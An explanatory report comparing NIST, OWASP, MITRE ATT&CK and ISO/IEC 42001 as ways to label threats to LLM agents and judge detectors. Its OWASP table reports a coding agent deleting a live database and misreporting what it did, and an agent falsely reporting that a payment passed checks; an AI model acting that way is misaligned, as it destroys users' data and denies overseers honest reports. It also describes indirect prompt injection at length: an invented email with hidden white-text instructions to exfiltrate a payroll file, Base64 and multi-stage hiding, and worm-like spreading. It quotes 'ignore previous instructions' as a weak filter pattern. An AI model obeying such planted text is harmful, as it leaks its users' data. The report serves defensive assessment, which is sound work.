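# NIST, OWASP, MITRE ATT&amp;CK and ISO/IEC 42001 as frameworks for classifying threats to LLM agents

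## Agents, threats, detectors and four kinds of framework

NIST, OWASP, MITRE ATT&CK and ISO/IEC 42001 are frameworks for describing and managing security risks, including those of software built on large language models (LLMs). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes guidance on AI risk, a taxonomy of attacks on AI and catalogues of security controls. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of risks. ATT&CK is a catalogue of how intruders behave that the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI.

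Companies that sell software for detecting attacks on LLM agents often label each thing their product detects with entries from all four frameworks. An alert about a suspicious email might carry OWASP's label for prompt injection, NIST's identifier NISTAML.015, a MITRE technique number and a reference to an ISO/IEC 42001 control. The four frameworks list different kinds of thing, so these labels aren't equivalent, though they look it on a dashboard. A vendor can also attach any of them without testing the product first.

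### How an LLM agent works

An LLM by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a program that calls an LLM and acts on the text it produces. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, describes a loop in which the program prompts the model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function that the output names) and puts the result into the next prompt.

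*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, writes the loop down formally. At step t the model receives the context

Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

where T is the user's task, the A's are the actions so far and the O's are the observations, i.e. what the tools returned. The model then samples its next action, Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ), with π standing for the LLM's probability distribution over possible outputs. If the output contains a tool call, the program runs the call, appends the result and goes round again. If it contains none, the run ends with an answer or a question for the user.

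As the notation shows, whatever a tool returned at step 2 is still in the context at step 20 and can affect what the agent does there. Because the model samples its output, the same malicious text may hijack one run but not the next, so a single test is weak evidence about a defence, whether the attack succeeds or fails.

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and sets out the agent's job. The agent's tools are functions for tasks such as reading mail, searching files and running code. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that, under this protocol, the server that offers a tool also supplies a free-text description of it, and the model picks tools based on those descriptions. Whoever writes a description can therefore influence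 which tool the model picks. Many agents also have a memory that carries notes from one session to later ones, so an instruction planted today may take effect next week. Some agents call other agents, whose replies enter the context as further observations.

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, or fragments of text. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for models sold as cloud services, ranks the inputs by privilege, with the developer's instructions first, then the user's request, then third-party content such as web pages, documents and tool outputs. Developers can train a model to follow that ranking, but nothing inside current models enforces it.

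### How text becomes an action

Prompt injection exploits this missing boundary with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the agent reads while doing its job, and the user is often the victim.

In an invented example, a bookkeeper asks an agent to read the morning's supplier emails and list the invoices due this week. The agent can read the inbox, search the firm's files and send email. One message contains an ordinary invoice and, in white type on a white background, an instruction to find the payroll file and send it to an "audit" address before doing anything else. The agent calls the inbox tool, and the program adds the whole message to the model's context, including the hidden instruction. At the next step, the model may call the file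 search instead of listing the invoices. The agent then sends an email with the payroll file attached. Finally, it lists the invoices correctly, so the bookkeeper has no reason to suspect anything.

Every tool call used a permission that the firm had granted, and the attack involved no malware or stolen password. The attacker also didn't need access to the conversation between the bookkeeper and the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, document or database record.

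Older software has had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that LLMs may never have such a fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and doesn't separate instructions from data as a database does. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf.

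He therefore advises developers to put fixed limits on what the agent can do, and not to rely only on keeping malicious content out. One simple rule he cites is that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. In the invoice case, the agent would lose access to the payroll file when it opened the supplier's message, so the hidden sentence would have no effect. Zhou and colleagues observe that defences which stop outside text from altering an agent's course also rule out tasks whose next step depends on outside text, including much of what people want agents for. Some risk remains in most useful deployments, and detectors are one way of dealing with it.

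### What a framework may list

Security frameworks contain several kinds of entry, and the invoice case has an example of each.

A threat is a possible source of damage. In this example, it is an outsider who wants the payroll data and can send the agent email. A weakness is a property of the system that lets the threat succeed. The firm's agent has at least two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, and the program leaves the file and mail tools available while the agent reads strangers' messages. An attack technique is a general method of exploiting weaknesses, in this case indirect prompt injection. The harm is the disclosure of the payroll file.

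Controls and requirements concern the defender. A control is a measure that reduces a risk, such as a rule that holds outgoing attachments until a person approves them. A detector is also a control. An organisational requirement is a duty that a standard places on the firm as a whole, such as assessing an AI system's risks before using it and recording the assessment.

MITRE divides the attacker's side more finely. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action, a technique as how the attacker achieves that goal, and a procedure as the specific way somebody carried out the technique. Hiding a sentence in white type in a supplier's email is a procedure. Putting the same sentence in a calendar invitation, in another language, would be a different procedure for the same technique, and a detector that catches the email might well miss the invitation.

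Confusing these kinds of entry leads to wrong conclusions about what a label implies. In their index, Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under three attacker objectives (disrupting a service, corrupting its behaviour and compromising privacy), always as NISTAML.015. An operator who sees that identifier on an alert knows the method but still has to find out whether the firm lost data. A label for a harm, such as a leak of sensitive data, doesn't identify the method, and a detector may recognise only one of the many ways the data can leak. Detections are linked even more loosely to organisational requirements, such as a duty to assess risks. A detector's logs are at most one piece of evidence that the firm does some of what the standard requires.

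### What a detector observes and reports

A detector can inspect an agent's loop at several points. In the invoice case, it might find the hidden sentence in the incoming message, flag a proposed tool call that searches for payroll data in a task about invoices, or detect from system events that an attachment is going to an unfamiliar address. David C recommends logging enough to support all of these checks, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool and API calls. He adds that attackers will probably need several attempts, so failed calls may reveal an attack early.

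Some detectors search for keywords. Others measure how improbable a passage is under a language model, which exposes certain machine-generated attacks. Many use a second LLM to classify text as harmful or harmless. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target these LLM-based detectors too, and that their failures may correlate with those of the model they monitor. If so, an attack that succeeds against the agent is more likely than average to evade the detector.

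A detector usually outputs a score. The operator sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert, blocks the action or pauses it for human approval. The vendor has generally decided in advance which framework labels go with each detection rule.

The detector's recall is the share of real attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually the false-positive rate too, so either figure means little without the other.

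Even together, recall and false-positive rate can mislead, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are attacks. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags nine of the attacks and about 100 harmless messages. Only one alert in twelve is genuine, and whoever has to read them all will probably stop. The false-positive rate also depends on the unit counted, since a 1% rate per message becomes a much higher rate per task if each task involves reading fifty messages.

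Coverage is the share of a framework's entries to which a vendor or security team has mapped at least one detection, so one can calculate it from a spreadsheet without running an attack. A vendor could map a rule that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to prompt injection and count that entry as covered, even though the rule's recall against a competent attacker might be close to zero. David C specifically warns about this type of filter, since an attacker can rephrase the instruction in endless ways.

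Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated security claim is true. The claim must be specific enough for a test to refute it. For example, a test could refute "flags at least 90% of indirect injections in email read by this agent, at a false-positive rate below 1%", but "covers prompt injection" is too vague to test.

### The four frameworks side by side

The frameworks serve different purposes, so a mapping to one can mean something different from a mapping to another. Shen and colleagues place OWASP's list for LLM applications at the component level, ATT&CK at the level of system actions such as file access and network connections, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework at the governance level. They work for a company and propose their own taxonomy, so they have some interest in finding gaps in the others. But Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction, reading OWASP's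 list as naming concrete threats, and ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework as working through risk management and obligations.

| Framework | Publisher | What one entry is | Intended user | Certification | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI and security publications | NIST, a US government agency | Depends on the publication: an outcome of a risk process, a class of attack, or a control | People who design, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems | None for the AI guidance, which is voluntary | No fixed cycle; the attack taxonomy appeared in January 2024 and in revised form in March 2025 |
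| OWASP Top 10 lists | OWASP, a non-profit foundation | A ranked risk, with attack scenarios and mitigations | Developers, architects, security teams and their managers | None | No fixed cycle; the latest list for LLM applications dates from August 2026 |
| MITRE ATT&CK | The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit | A technique or sub-technique, under one or more tactics | Teams working on detection, threat intelligence and security architecture | None for products or organisations that use it | Twice a year |
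| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | A requirement or control for an organisation's management of AI | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Yes, for an organisation's management system, from an independent certification body | First edition in 2023; ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |

Of the four frameworks, only ISO/IEC 42001 offers certification. The certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI and does not rate a product's ability to detect threats. Anyone can use ATT&CK for free, and MITRE states that it endorses none of the organisations that do, so a vendor's ATT&CK label is the vendor's own claim.

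ATT&CK's pace of change matters because product labels based on it go out of date. In April 2026, version 19 split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. A product that still shows the old tactic has an outdated label, even if its detection works as before. Version 20 followed in October with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. A coverage percentage therefore needs a version number, since the total by which the vendor divides can change every six months.

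The frameworks also refer to each other. OWASP (2026) maps the risks in its latest list for LLM applications to NIST, to a MITRE catalogue of software weaknesses and to ATLAS, MITRE's companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI. These links help people who use different documents discuss the same attack. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS as a shared vocabulary, having found that teams without one often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise".

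A shared vocabulary is useful, but it does not show how well a detector performs. Zhou and colleagues remark that industry and regulatory frameworks list risks but do not evaluate concrete mechanisms. A buyer can therefore learn from a label what the vendor means the detector to catch, but not whether it will. That depends on the attacks the detector meets, including ones its makers never thought of, and Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look very strong until somebody tries an unforeseen attack on them. What evidence, beyond the label, would give a buyer, an auditor or an operator good reason to believe that the detector will catch an attack of the named kind?

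## NIST: risk functions, an attack taxonomy and security controls

When a product is described as "mapped to NIST", buyers have to find out which NIST document the vendor means, because most of the six likely candidates don't classify attacks. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI 100-1, or AI RMF) sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of AI, and the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) applies it to systems such as LLMs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) classifies attacks. SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt it to AI. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing security risk, to AI.

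A detector that flags hidden instructions in a bookkeeper's email could carry a label from almost any of these documents.

| Document | What one entry is | Entry a vendor might cite for this detector | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF (AI 100-1) | An outcome of managing risk | Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience | Version 1.0, January 2023; no revised draft by April 2026 |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | A risk, with suggested actions | Information Security | Final, July 2024 |
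| Attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) | A class of attack | Indirect Prompt Injection, NISTAML.015 | Final, March 2025 |
| SP 800-53 | A control | System Monitoring, SI-4 | Final; Revision 5, 2020, with later updates |
| Overlays of SP 800-53 for AI | A control adapted to one kind of AI system | None yet for agents | In development in December 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | A security outcome, with guidance for AI | An outcome under "Detect" | Preliminary draft, December 2025; public draft planned for 2026 |

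### The AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile

NIST divides the AI RMF into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and decides who is responsible for AI risk. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it assesses those risks, and under Manage, it prioritises and addresses them. Each function contains categories, which contain subcategories, and product labels usually cite a subcategory.

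Measure 2.7 is the measure that most obviously applies to a security product. Its text is a single sentence, in which an AI system's security and resilience "are evaluated and documented". The sentence describes an activity, but doesn't name any attacks or set a pass mark. A firm could plant hidden instructions in fifty test emails, find that its agent follows all of them, and still fulfil Measure 2.7 by writing up the result. The Manage function covers what the firm does next.

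A detector can still contribute to that activity. The vendor product page *NIST AI RMF for AI Agents*, from Prefactor, offers to "turn agent activity into NIST AI RMF evidence" by observing and evaluating every action an agent takes. Such a record could help an auditor check which tools the agent called and whether anyone followed up on alerts. It is much weaker evidence about recall, because an attack that the detector missed looks like ordinary activity in the log. Estimating recall requires planting a known number of attacks and counting how many the detector flags.

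NIST hosts a crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The AI RMF may change, since the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision. No new draft had appeared by April 2026, according to AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a reference page with no named author.

The Generative AI Profile addresses threats somewhat more directly. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false output, harmful bias and breaches of intellectual property, and suggests actions for each under the subcategories of the AI RMF. The risk "Information Security" covers both direct and indirect prompt injection and the possibility that a model helps people attack other computers. A filter that stops employees from requesting malware and a detector that scans an agent's inbox could therefore both fall under this risk, although they would address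 almost entirely different attacks. The theft of the payroll file would fit both "Information Security" and "Data Privacy".

### How the taxonomy classifies an attack

Only the taxonomy, AI 100-2, has attacks as its entries. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack along five axes, which the bookkeeper's case illustrates.

| Axis | Values for attacks on generative AI | The bookkeeper's case |
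|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative, as opposed to predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's objective | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise, misuse enablement | Privacy compromise, by way of an integrity violation |
| Attacker's capability | Control of training data, of the model or of resources; query access | Resource control |
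| Attacker's knowledge | White-box, grey-box or black-box | Probably black-box |

Predictive systems sort or score things, as a spam filter does, while generative systems produce text, images or other content. An attack on availability stops people from using the system, an integrity violation makes the system serve the attacker's ends, and a privacy compromise exposes restricted information. Misuse enablement, which applies only to generative AI, means bypassing the owner's restrictions on the system, for example with a jailbreak that makes a chatbot give dangerous advice.

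The capability axis separates direct from indirect prompt injection. An attacker with query access can send the model prompts, and one with resource control can alter something the model will read while it runs, such as a web page, a document or the supplier's email.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system; in a black-box attack, little or nothing about its workings; and in a grey-box attack, something in between. The white-box category includes adaptive attacks, which take the system's defences into account. The attacker's knowledge may be the most useful of the five axes for a buyer, though it rarely appears on a product label. An attacker who has bought the same detector can privately try different wordings on it until one gets through. A recall figure from tests with attackers who had never seen the detector is a poor guide to its performance against such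 an attacker, so a vendor should state how much the attackers in its tests knew.

The identifiers carry only part of this information. From NISTAML.015, an operator can tell that an attack was an indirect prompt injection and infer the type of system, the stage and the attacker's capability, but not the attacker's knowledge or purpose. Some identifiers are more specific. NISTAML.039, "Compromising connected resources", covers attacks that make a model leak private information from the sources it can access. One example is an email assistant that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, which is close to what happened to the payroll file. A detector with access to the outgoing message can reasonably assign NISTAML.039, but one that scans only incoming mail has to infer the outcome from the hidden instruction.

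The numbering is also inconsistent. Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's parameters or supplies a corrupted model, has three identifiers (.011, .026 and .051). Two other identifiers, .016 for availability attacks through indirect injection and .017 for attacks that set the model a time-consuming task, appear in the text but not in the index. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice about an error on the page where the index begins, which a later revision will correct. If one vendor built its labels from the index and another from the full text, their products could label the same attack differently even if neither vendor made a mistake.

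### How much one identifier covers

NISTAML.015 covers attacks that have little in common beyond their route into the model. An attacker can disrupt availability by injecting instructions to finish a long task before answering, to avoid a search tool the model is supposedly not allowed to use, or to replace letters with lookalike characters so that later calls to other software fail. Integrity attacks include false summaries, recommendations for fraudulent products and the complete hijacking of an agent. In one proof-of-concept privacy attack, the injected text made a chatbot persuade the user to reveal their name, which the chatbot then passed to the attacker through a web address.

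The simplest way to hide these instructions is to write them in white text on a white background. Vassilev and colleagues also describe instructions encoded in Base64, which look like a meaningless string until the model decodes them. In a multi-stage injection, the first message only directs the model to another resource, which contains the real instruction. Researchers have used optimisation to generate trigger strings that still work after a retrieval system has cut a document into pieces and filtered them. An injected email can also contain instructions for an email assistant to send similar emails to all of the user's contacts, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm.

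A detector that compares an email's visible text with its underlying code should be good at finding white text. It may be unable to detect an attack in which the email openly says that the payment terms are on the supplier's website and the malicious instruction is on that website. NISTAML.015 is the correct label for both attacks. To judge what the label implies about a detector, a buyer therefore needs the list of procedures that the vendor tested, preferably with a recall figure for each.

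Vassilev and colleagues devote half a page to agents. They explain that agents are open to the same attacks as other generative systems, but that the consequences can be worse because a hijacked agent may run code or send data out. They describe research on agent security as still at an early stage, which was a fair description in March 2025. The index has no entries specific to agents, such as an instruction planted in an agent's memory, a misleading tool description or an injection that one agent passes to another.

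Most of these cases fit the category of indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), because the attacker controls something that the model reads. But an alert that contains only this identifier omits information the operator needs to respond. For instance, it doesn't show whether the instruction is in the agent's memory, in which case deleting the original email won't remove it.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

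The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the surrounding software to other taxonomies, so no NISTAML identifier applies if somebody steals the password to the agent's mail account and reads the payroll file directly. The taxonomy also excludes failures without an attacker, such as an agent misreading its task and deleting a folder. Even the entry "Misaligned Outputs" (.027) refers to outputs that an attacker has caused.

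Vassilev and colleagues offer their terms as a starting point and don't claim to be exhaustive. They note that researchers posted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. A detector with a rule for every identifier in the index would still have no rule for some published attacks.

They also give theoretical reasons to doubt claims of near-perfect detection. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model misjudges them. Florian Tramèr showed that detecting them is equivalent to building a classifier that they can't fool, which researchers have found very hard. Fang and colleagues showed that reliably detecting inputs unlike a model's training data can be impossible when those inputs overlap with ordinary ones.

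Neither result is about prompt injection in agents, so neither proves that a detector for it must fail. But the second does describe a familiar difficulty. Suppliers often write things like "please send the signed form to our accounts department", and an attacker can ask for the payroll file in the same polite tone. A detector that uses only the wording has little evidence to distinguish the two. It has a better chance if it is also given the bookkeeper's task and can determine that the task has nothing to do with payroll.

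Vassilev and colleagues write that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so papers routinely report results that can't be compared because they rest on different assumptions. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves and to report its effects on several properties together. If researchers measure only the property that improved, the defence may look better than it is.

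Like David C, Vassilev and colleagues advise application designers to limit what a successful injection can do, for example by using several LLMs with different permissions, so that the LLM that reads strangers' messages cannot access private files. This advice is closer in subject to NIST's control catalogue than to its taxonomy.

### SP 800-53 and the missing agent overlays

SP 800-53 is much older than LLM agents. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Each control has an identifier and describes something an organisation or its systems should do. AC-6, for instance, is least privilege, which means users and programs get only the access they need for their tasks. In the bookkeeper's case, applying AC-6 strictly might have kept the agent away from the payroll file.

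A detector fits most naturally under SI-4, System Monitoring. Under this control, an organisation monitors its systems for attacks and signs of attack, according to objectives it defines. The detector contributes directly if those objectives include hidden instructions in email, but a firm whose objectives mention only network intrusions can satisfy SI-4 without looking at prompts. When a vendor attaches the SI-4 label, it cannot know whether its detector contributes, because the objectives are in the customer's own documents.

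An assessor can at least examine how the firm has implemented a control, and NIST's companion guide, SP 800-53A, includes testing among its assessment methods. An SI-4 label could lead to useful evidence if the assessor sends the agent malicious emails and checks whether an alert appears. An assessor who only confirms that the firm has installed a monitoring product will learn much less.

Overlays could make such assessments more specific. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance. An overlay's writers start from a standard NIST baseline for a typical system, then tailor it by adding or removing controls and explaining how the rest apply to a particular kind of system. An overlay for agents might specify which tool calls an organisation should monitor under SI-4, or how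 least privilege applies to an agent that reads email from unknown senders. Vendors and assessors would then have a common description to test against.

NIST hasn't published a control overlay for AI agents. It released a concept paper for its overlthe project in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. In early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems among its "proposed use cases", with no draft for either. A vendor can say that it follows the project or maps its product to existing SP 800-53 controls, but it can't yet claim to meet a NIST overlay for agents.

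COSIS was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, until October 2026. The new name follows Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now and that agencies needn't alter earlier documents. SP 800-53 already used "SI" as the prefix for its System and Information Integrity controls, so SI-4 doesn't refer specifically to super intelligence.

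### The draft Cyber AI Profile

The Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, groups the security outcomes an organisation wants under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is organised around those outcomes and adds considerations for AI. The AI RMF also has a function called "Govern", so the label "NIST: Govern" is ambiguous unless it also names the document.

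The draft has three focus areas: securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST calls the first area "Secure", and Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives a customer service system as an example. A detector that protects an agent falls under "Secure". If the detector is itself an LLM, it also uses AI for defence, so a vendor could reasonably cite both areas.

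NIST released this preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to publish an initial public draft during 2026, with mappings from more documents to the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST has published a general method for such mappings (IR 8477). Since the text was open to change, a vendor that cites the profile should give the date of the draft it used.

### CAISI's work on agents

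NIST's most direct work on agents comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the executive order. On 8 January, NIST (2026) published the centre's request for information on agent security. Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST RFI*, a news summary, describes three sources of risk in the request. Malicious data may reach a sound model, as in indirect prompt injection. The model itself may be insecure, for example because somebody poisoned its training data. Or a model may do damage without an attacker, by pursuing a badly specified goal. The attack taxonomy covers only the first two sources, so an organisation that relies on NISTAML identifiers alone won't have a label for the third.

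In February 2026 the centre also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to the American National Standards Institute's announcement, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it has three parts: support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. These are plans for producing standards, so a product can't conform to them.

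The responses to the January request are summarized in NIST's report 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract describes it as an overview of what the commenters wrote. They widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting. These are the commenters' views, though NIST may well share them. A trade page, Tech Jack Solutions' *NIST CAISI Publishes AI Agent Security Analysis*, instead presents the report as CAISI's conclusion that existing controls aren't enough and that SP 800-53 needs overlays for agents.

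*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the filings by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, finds that almost all commenters, including Amazon and Microsoft, want NIST to extend its existing documents to cover agents rather than start a new framework. Many of these companies have already invested heavily in complying with those documents, so their preference is unsurprising, though it may still be right. The commenters also rank indirect prompt injection as the leading threat and consider defences inside the model insufficient. These views are informed opinion from people who build and study agents, and they don't show how many incidents have occurred or how well any particular detector works.

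CAISI has tested how easily attackers can hijack agents. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guidelines, voluntary standards and evaluations of AI systems among the centre's tasks, but not certification of security products. A buyer who wants an independent check of a detector with NIST labels has to commission one or find a tester who has already done it.

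## OWASP: ranked lists of risks for LLM applications and agents

Unlike Vassilev and colleagues, who classify attacks without ranking them, OWASP ranks the ten risks it considers most serious in each of its lists and advises developers on how to reduce them. Two of these lists matter for LLM agents. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose third version came out in August 2026, covers programs that use an LLM as a component. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, covers agents themselves. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security company, OWASP first drew this boundary explicitly in 2026 and considers neither list complete without the other. Both lists apply to the bookkeeper's agent, so a vendor could cite either one for a detector that protects it.

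### What an entry contains

An entry describes the risk and gives common examples, one or more attack scenarios and a set of mitigations. The attack scenario in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* closely resembles the bookkeeper's case. A personal assistant app has access to someone's mailbox to summarise incoming mail, but the plugin its developer chose can also send mail. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it.

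OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated LLM output lead to damaging actions, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. It names three root causes, and the scenario has all of them. The plugin includes a function the task doesn't need (excessive functionality), the app's login allows more than reading (excessive permissions), and the app sends mail without a person's approval (excessive autonomy). The remedies are a read-only plugin, a read-only login, and a person who reviews every draft and sends it manually.

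OWASP lists monitoring and rate limits among the measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency" but can limit the damage. It also recommends that the mail server or database decide whether an action is allowed, rather than leaving that decision to an LLM. The same reasoning counts against relying on a detector that is itself an LLM. A detector labelled "Excessive Agency" may therefore be worth having, but if it only raises alerts, the agent keeps every permission that made the attack possible. A detector that holds outgoing mail until a person approves it is closer to what OWASP recommends.

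### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP based earlier editions on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, it also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, reports these figures. Invicti gives the same figures and adds that the practitioners' vote had a weight of three-quarters and the incident data one-quarter.

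OWASP's public announcements are less specific. Its press release (OWASP, 2026) quotes Wilson on testing expertise against "thousands of real-world incidents", but gives neither the exact number of incidents nor the weights. This report therefore relies on Invicti's account of the full document for the 75/25 split.

| 2026 number | Risk | 2025 number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | LLM01 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend |
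| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | Exposure of confidential data through an unauthorised channel |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | LLM06 | Tools, permissions or autonomy that allow damaging actions |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | LLM03 | Compromised models, data or software from third parties |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | Tampering with the data that shapes a model |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | Requests that use up computing resources or run up costs |
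| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 | Credible but wrong output that affects a decision or action |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage | Disclosure of instructions, tool definitions and other text the user can't see |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | Flaws in the numerical indexes a system uses to find documents for the model |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | Other software that uses the model's output without checking it |

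Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the vote, but on incident data alone it would have missed the top ten. The weights, 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the incident data, may not be enough to explain why it stayed in first place. If OWASP had simply taken a weighted average of the two rankings, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If that means it ranked second in both, it would have scored 2 and topped the list. OWASP presumably combined more detailed measures than ranks, such as vote shares, or made a judgement at the end.

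According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argues that the low count understates the risk because defenders work hard against prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. This is plausible, but one could defend any popular risk with few recorded incidents in the same way. Evidence of attempted attacks, including failed ones, would be a better test. The count may also be low because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, which the maker can fix, and a weakness common to all current LLMs doesn't fit that format well.

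Misinformation had the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data. It rose only from ninth to seventh. Invicti suspects that many practitioners still picture a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window, when the answer may now trigger a tool call. The final ranking mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. A firm whose agent writes production code without review might reasonably rank Misinformation much higher.

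### The ten agent risks

OWASP made the agentic list without a comparable scoring exercise. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with contributing to the list, and an expert board with reviewing it. The board included Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's attack taxonomy, and employees of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and the security vendor Zenity. That is a good range of expertise, though some of these companies also sell products that address the risks on the list.

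The examples below come mainly from Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by the list's co-lead.

| Code and risk | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads replaces its goal with an attacker's. | An email makes Microsoft's Copilot send out a thread it should only summarise. |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent does harm with a tool it has permission to use. | An agent with orders to clean up "old items" deletes valid records. |
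| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials or rights meant for another user, agent or task. | A powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent, which an attacker uses to publish private code. |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent relies on an outside tool, model or agent that somebody has tampered with. | A tool for the code-hosting site GitHub returns text that steers the agent into further operations. |
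| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or fetches unsafe code and runs it. | Auto-GPT, an early agent, obeys a web page and runs a script that breaks out of its container. |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in stored memory or documents distorts the agent's later work. | Text planted in the memory of Google's Gemini affects its answers weeks later. |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents. | A fake agent with a copied description receives other agents' instructions. |
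| ASI08 Cascading Failures | An error spreads because connected agents act on each other's output. | A false alarm from one agent leads others to shut down a network. |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent's account sounds reliable. | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment after the agent reports that it passed all checks. |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts outside its intended purpose. | A coding agent on the platform Replit deletes a live database and misreports what it did. |

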